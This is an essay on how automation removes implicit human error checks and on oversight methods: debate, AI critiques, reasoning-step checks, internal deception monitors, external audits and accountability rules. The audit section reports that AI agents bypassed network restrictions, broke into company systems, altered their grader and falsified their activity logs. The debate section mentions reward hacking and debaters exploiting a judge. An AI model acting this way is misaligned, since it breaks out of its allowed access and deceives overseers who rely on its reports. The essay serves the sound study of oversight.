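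| Those who fall short | May not serve | Must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming |
| Practice for rare events | Not part of this rule | Specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator if necessary |

Reactor operators also take an operating test every year. Without the test and the abnormal events, an operator could meet the minimum by watching a plant run smoothly, which Bainbridge would not have considered adequate practice.

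The rule on takeoffs and landings may not cover the skills pilots are most likely to lose. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues (2014), pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. In 2013 the US aviation regulator, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 a government inspector found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

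Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who review AI's work. A law firm could require each paralegal to check a certain number of briefs a quarter without software, test all paralegals every year on briefs with planted errors, and supervise anyone who falls below the standard. The firm would base the number of briefs on how many errors it needs the paralegals to catch.

### Learning the work with AI

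Newcomers who start with AI may never acquire the checking skills that experienced staff risk losing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by the AI company Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is a large part of checking AI-written code.

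Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then took it away. In the better controlled of two experiments, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the group without AI solved 77%. Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Because people chose how to use the AI, this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand.

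Other experiments found that AI helped. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical subject and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Neither test allowed AI. Most of these students had used AI to explain ideas. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later.

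University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* also reports a favourable result, from a trial with about 100 law students. Those who had used AI to bring together legal materials did better on a later analysis that everyone wrote without it. The researchers suggest that AI gave them a better foundation for that analysis, so the result doesn't show that they would also do better on an unrelated case. Contractor and Reyes cite another study, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

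*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments on how AI affects people's skills and finds that the results vary with how much of the thinking the person does. Some of the strongest evidence comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), who randomly assigned about 1,000 school students to different versions of an AI maths tutor. A version that gave answers raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. An office could set up its software to show junior staff where to look before telling them what is wrong.

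It would also have to test them without the software. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse without it than their scores with it suggested. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap among maths students. After ChatGPT's release, their results on questions that AI could easily answer got worse in supervised tests and better in unsupervised ones, relative to their results on questions it could not. A manager who looks only at AI-assisted work could therefore see it improve while the staff became worse at checking it.

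### Exercises in place of routine work

An organisation can keep a skill without keeping the job in which people used to learn it. Gan and Gan propose simulations and other designed exercises, and cite a review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Exercises can help document reviewers, who may see few serious errors in ordinary work and seldom learn which ones they missed. A trainer can plant 20 errors in an afternoon's exercise and then show the reviewer every one they missed.

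But the exercises take time that the software was supposed to save. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A simulator also cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

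This limit matters most for implicit checks. A trainer can plant fabricated citations, but would probably not think of an invoice whose tax is too high because its first page is missing. The clerk who noticed that error also knew the supplier and the order, and a reviewer who only does exercises wouldn't learn such things.

Gan and Gan propose an experiment to find out whether automation erodes skill and whether training exercises prevent it. An organisation would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, and separately choose at random which teams received the exercises. It would test everyone before they got the tool, and again at intervals with the tool switched off, using documents with and without planted errors. If skill declined only in the teams without the exercises, the exercises would adequately replace the lost practice, at least for the errors in the test.

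Such an experiment would need many reviewers. Even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound documents measures one person's skill too roughly to show the loss expected in a single period. Detecting the average loss reliably would take more than 70 people, each tested twice, by a rough calculation from Gan and Gan's figures. The organisation could instead wait longer between tests, so that the loss was larger. It should also plant some kinds of error that the training never mentioned. If trained reviewers caught only the kinds they had practised, the exercises would have preserved the explicit check for those errors but not the implicit check for others.

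## Oversight properties that alignment proposals would need to rebuild

Training exercises keep people good at finding the kinds of errors that trainers think to plant, but clerks, nurses and navigators also caught errors that nobody had planned for, because of how they worked with each other and with the material. Alignment research mostly concerns the AI systems themselves. If AI takes over such work, somebody also has to decide which features of the old way of working to rebuild.

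### The argument and its premises

The case for rebuilding them has four steps:

1. Institutions have relied partly on implicit checks to keep errors out of their documents.
2. AI removes some of the people who supplied those checks, or leaves them only to approve its output.
3. A well-behaved model does not replace the checks by itself.
4. An organisation that wants to keep the protection therefore has to design it in.

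Even a well-behaved model would need these checks, because it can be honest, follow its instructions and still produce a false result. Given the Robodebt rule and the tax office's annual figures, it would have calculated the same false debts. A better model might object to the rule, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test instead of cheating on it. But Australian officials also objected to averaging, and the department carried on. A model's objection can protect people only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

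Better models may also make fewer errors. Suppose people's drafts contain 1,000 errors a year, a typist happens to stop 20% of them, and a paralegal catches half of the rest, which leaves 400. If AI replaces the drafter and the typist, and its drafts contain 600 errors, the paralegal leaves 300, so the office is better off even without the typist. But the AI's errors may be harder to spot. If the paralegal catches 30% of them instead of 50%, 420 remain, which is more than before even though the drafts contain 40% fewer errors.

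Some of the old checks weren't worth much, such as the hand copying of doctors' orders in the Boston hospitals. An office can also plant errors to measure how well an explicit check works, then improve it. That is a good reason to replace an implicit check with an explicit one when the errors are predictable, as fabricated citations are, but a weaker reason when they aren't.

The argument therefore justifies rebuilding a lost check only where the check stopped errors that the remaining people and software would miss, and where those errors did enough harm to outweigh the effort the check took.

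### Properties that helped people catch errors

A replacement for these review steps needs to meet Seifert and Hutchins's four conditions for detecting an error. The later cases add requirements for correction, because someone who detects an error may be unable to get it corrected.

| Property | Example | Example of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the work | A quartermaster could see the novice's chart | Pharmacists never received an electronic order for a transplant drug |
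| Knowledge to judge it | Nurses questioned doctors' doses | Secretaries could copy a dose without knowing whether it was safe |
| A task of one's own that fails if the input is wrong | A clerk couldn't settle a bill until the file made sense | Australian officers could calculate a debt without real pay records |
| A different viewpoint | A statistician improved papers that clinicians had also reviewed | Programmers who worked separately made the same mistakes |
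| Traceable sources | Judge Wingate's staff must print every cited case | Lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the law attributed to them |
| Time | Compliance officers wrote to employers for missing pay records | Busy navigators had less time to watch one another |
| Authority to stop the work | Pharmacists could reject an order | Officials who doubted Robodebt could not halt it |
| Personal answerability | A lawyer who signs a filing without a reasonable inquiry risks a sanction | The online system could send a bill that no officer had seen |
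| Correction that reaches the author | The quartermaster explained the mistake to the novice | Tribunals cancelled single debts while the department kept averaging |

An implicit check differs from a review most clearly in that the person doing it has their own task to finish, and an error can stop them from finishing it. A reviewer can approve a wrong document and be done, but the plotter on a ship could not mark a position until the three bearing lines met. The check works only if there is no easy way around the problem. Once the department allowed its officers to average annual earnings, they no longer needed the payslips that would have exposed the error.

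The evidence that personal answerability makes people check more carefully is weaker. It seems likely that it does, but *BMJ* referees who had to sign their reports found no more errors than those who didn't.

### Debate before a judge

One method of scalable oversight is *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. When developers use debate for training, the verdict determines the reward. The proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for its flaws. If so, the judge only has to recognise an error once the opponent points it out.

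Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When only one copy argued, for either the true or the false statement, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Even after a two-sided debate, more than two fifths of participants chose the false statement, compared with the half expected from random guessing.

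A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges gained less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Discussion could also do harm in panels of similar judges, where outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more diverse panels, they gave it up more often when they were wrong, which is some evidence that a different viewpoint helps.

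A judge may also pick a winner for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as an early framing of the evidence, a logical fallacy, jargon or extra length. On average, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

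The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out a fallacy, which is the main protection debate should offer.

Researchers have begun to train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, this work gave the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. They also cite an experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

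### Critiques written by AI

Most of debate's benefit may come from a single criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve coding problems or visual puzzles and a weaker model judge whether each solution was right. In some runs the judge read only the solver's defence of its answer, and in others it also read a critic's assessment. Adding the critic improved the judge's decisions for three of five model pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Leaving out the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

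In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken, rather like the junior doctors who left allergies to the pharmacists. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Objections to a computer program are also unusually easy to check, because the critic can name an input on which the program fails.

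A critic can sometimes help an author more capable than itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved stronger models' answers. Poor critiques helped less, and in one test that gave the model 16 attempts at each problem, it did slightly worse with the worst critiques than with none.

AI critiques of scientific papers are already good. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best-rated human referee. The AI reviewers also raised issues that no human referee had mentioned. But they repeated one another's points far more than human referees did, so a second AI reviewer probably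 adds less than a second person would. Using models from different companies only partly solves this, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that AI judges' errors remain correlated even then.

In a small feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) found that a detailed AI critique covered a lot of evidence but also influenced which issues human supervisors attended to. A supervisor who reads the critique first may work through its list and stop. The supervisor then gains knowledge but loses a viewpoint different from the AI's, unless they wrote down their own concerns beforehand.

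### Checking the steps of a model's reasoning

Developers can also supervise the steps of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. A person or another model reads the written reasoning and marks each step as right or wrong, which shows where an argument first goes wrong. This lets the checker see more of the work, provided the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

A solution can avoid the task even if every step is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of *bisection*, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. A model that uses bisection on a problem meant to test mathematical analysis may make no mistakes yet do none of the analysis. When the researchers used a step checker to look for such shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one.

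A Robodebt calculation could have passed the same kind of check, because the arithmetic was correct. To catch a false debt, the checker would have had to ask whether the method suited the question.

### Monitors inside the model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers while a model gives, for example, honest and deceptive answers, and train a small program to tell the two apart. The program can then monitor the model during ordinary work and raise an alarm. It offers a different view of the model because it relies on these internal numbers rather than on what the model writes.

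The numbers are hard to interpret, however. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of a model's internal patterns may not match any human concept, and researchers can identify others only roughly. Even a perfect detector of deception would miss an honest mistake, such as a model copying a damages figure of $12 million from a letter that should have said $1.2 million. A monitor that detected uncertainty might help with fabricated citations, but it would still have to compare the letter with other documents to catch the wrong sum.

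### Auditors from outside the company

External auditors can bring knowledge and a viewpoint that the developer lacks. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this but objects that the evaluators still can't stop anything. It compares the plan with bank supervision, in which the bank does not control the supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend.

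An audit can also come too late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit about two months later, in July.

The agents also altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore recommend that a separate system, never the agent, record what an agent did. An auditor who reads only the agent's log cannot trace its entries to a source.

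### Comparing the methods

The following ratings are judgements based on how each method works, since nobody has measured all nine properties.

| Property | Debate | AI-written critique | Checking reasoning steps | Internal monitor | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the work | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the steps are genuine | Partly | If the contract grants it |
| Knowledge to judge it | Partly, from the debaters | If the critic is good enough | Partly | For the patterns it was trained on | Yes, with the right experts |
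| A task that fails if the input is wrong | No | No | No | No | No |
| A different viewpoint | Partly | Partly | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Traceable sources | If the rules require them | If the rules require them | Partly | No | Partly |
| Time | Saves some | Saves some | Saves little if people check | Works as the model runs | Often late |
| Authority to stop the work | No | No | No | If it can block an action | Rarely |
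| Personal answerability | Only a human judge | No | Only a human checker | No | Partly |
| Correction that reaches the author | Yes, in training | Yes, if the model revises | Yes, in training | Possible | Possible |

None of these methods normally gives the checker a task it can't finish when the input is wrong. A judge, a critic and an auditor can all finish by approving something false. Developers could add such a task by asking a second agent to rebuild a result from the raw data without seeing the first agent's answer, or to quote the passage of a court decision that supports each statement of law. The second agent would get stuck if the data or the decision didn't exist. It would need permission to report that it was stuck, or it might invent something to finish the task.

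### Deciding who can say no

Authority and answerability have to come from the organisation that uses the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers, and the companies and governments that use their systems, to say publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system and who answers for approving it. They also want the public to be told who outside the organisation checks that decision, what those outsiders can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

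An acceptable answer would name a person, give a date and a number, and either describe a stop that someone has used or tested or admit that no one has. The number could be how many decisions changed after a challenge, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than the number of stops. They propose that a named person own every consequential decision, and that an independently funded supervisor be able to halt specified actions, such as releasing a model above a certain capability level. Each AI agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

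Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each generation of a system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and a single team reviews them all, taking six months for each. The first review ends six months after its model is ready, the second eight months after, and the third ten. The company would be building new models on old ones whose problems nobody had yet assessed, which they call *review debt*. They acknowledge that a long review can be poor and a short one excellent, so the two times are warning signs, not measures of safety.

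The support for these measures comes mostly from analogies with banking, aviation and other fields, and their proponents concede that theory doesn't establish that the measures will work. In one of their own examples, Switzerland's financial regulator had wide powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

These measures would have addressed Robodebt's main failure better than another reviewer would, because many people had detected the problem but none could stop the scheme. The measures would do less about errors that nobody in authority has heard of. Toyota's cord comes closest to an implicit check among the older mechanisms that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Any worker on the production line could pull it to stop the factory, and nobody was allowed to punish them for it. This gives authority to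 people who notice a fault while doing another job, though it helps only if such people are still there.

### Scoring a job before automating it

An organisation could instead ask what a person contributes before removing them. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a five-test protocol developed at an AI laboratory of the bank Santander. Automation must first offer a net benefit of at least 15%. The job then gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of four risks: loss of unwritten knowledge, reduced ability to recover from failures, exposure to regulation, and loss of trust. If any score is 0.70 or more, the organisation keeps the person in some role. A final check catches jobs with several moderate risks.

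The score for unwritten knowledge is

0.4 × (1 − K) + 0.3 × I + 0.3 × C

where K is the share of the job's judgement that people can write down, I is how hard the knowledge would be to recover, and C is how much depends on the job. In the protocol's illustrative examples, senior reviews of software architecture score 0.80, so people keep doing them. Invoice entry scores 0.00, and the organisation automates it.

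The accounts clerk who worked out that a page was missing had a job much like invoice entry. A score of zero would be right only if such work involved almost no judgement and no exceptions, which was untrue in her office. Correcting the first term might not change the decision. Even if none of a clerk's judgement could be written down, that term would add only 0.4, and the job would still pass unless the other two terms added at least 0.3.

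Analysts fill in 40 fields about each job, including how often exceptions occur and whether the person detects new kinds of threat. No field records how many errors the person catches that everyone else would miss. The answers also depend on whom the analyst asks. For example, the senior attorney who thought chimpanzees could code documents would presumably have given the coders the lowest mark for judgement. An organisation could improve the protocol by watching the work and recording people's queries for a few months before scoring the job.

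The protocol also warns when at least 80% of the time in a process goes to automated tasks, but it drops the warning if regulation requires a person at some step. But Robodebt's interim version involved officers in every case, and they applied the same false averages. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say the protocol is at an early stage. Experts at the laboratory agreed on the weights and thresholds, and a study of past automation decisions has not yet produced results.

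### Making error correction part of a safety review

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose that safety reviews assess whether an AI system improves or weakens an institution's ability to correct errors. The institution would have to make this assessment before counting faster work as progress. The paper uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement, so an auditor can learn very little from that reviewer's signature.

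Proposed measures of oversight include the average review time, the share of planted errors that reviewers detect, how often reviewers override the system, and the share of seriously wrong outputs corrected before anyone acts on them. Several measures are needed because each can mislead. For example, a reviewer who approves almost everything may be careless or may be reviewing an excellent system, and planted errors help to show which.

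Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but no new data. Their question, whether a system has weakened error correction, is hard to answer because an institution needs to know how well it corrected errors before adopting the system. It can measure this only while the old process is still running, by planting errors or comparing successive versions of its documents. An institution that waits until after automating can measure how good its current checks are, but it can't determine how much error correction it lost.

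The review should include the last property in the list, because catching an error helps little if the process keeps producing it. An institution could count how often the same kind of error recurs after someone reports it.

### Whether AI destroys institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) doubt that safeguards like these can be enough. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", including the rule of law, universities and the press. Their reasons are that AI erodes expertise because people stop practising their skills and passing them on, removes the points in a decision at which people reflect and disagree, and isolates people who would otherwise learn to work together.

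The first two effects resemble the loss of implicit checks, but Hartzog and Silbey go much further, holding that these effects follow from how AI systems work when people use them as intended, even if the systems respect privacy and equality. On their view, a decision can also lose legitimacy even when it is correct. For example, if software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn only that the cost has gone up, and not whether there was a good reason.

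Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replied that the argument has no stated baseline for judging AI. In the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that it seems to compare AI with ideal institutions rather than the flawed ones that exist. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may be choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, finds this reply somewhat beside the point. He reads Hartzog and Silbey as arguing for precaution against an irreversible loss, for which the usual weighing of harms and benefits may be inadequate. But he also thinks that institutions were declining before AI, as their members lost respect for roles and rules, and that AI is speeding up the decline.

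Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article but says its claim applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay treats AI as a new *social technology*, comparable to markets and bureaucracy, that will relieve some problems, worsen others and create new ones.

The hospital and screening results count against the claim that automation necessarily makes institutions worse at catching errors. But in both cases, people had added new checks and could measure the harm they were trying to prevent. The results provide little evidence about legitimacy, or about what happens to a profession over decades.

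Robodebt fits parts of both positions. It removed a conversation between officer and recipient, much as Hartzog and Silbey would predict. But it used no generative AI, and officials ignored correct objections from people, so they would probably have ignored the same objections from a model.
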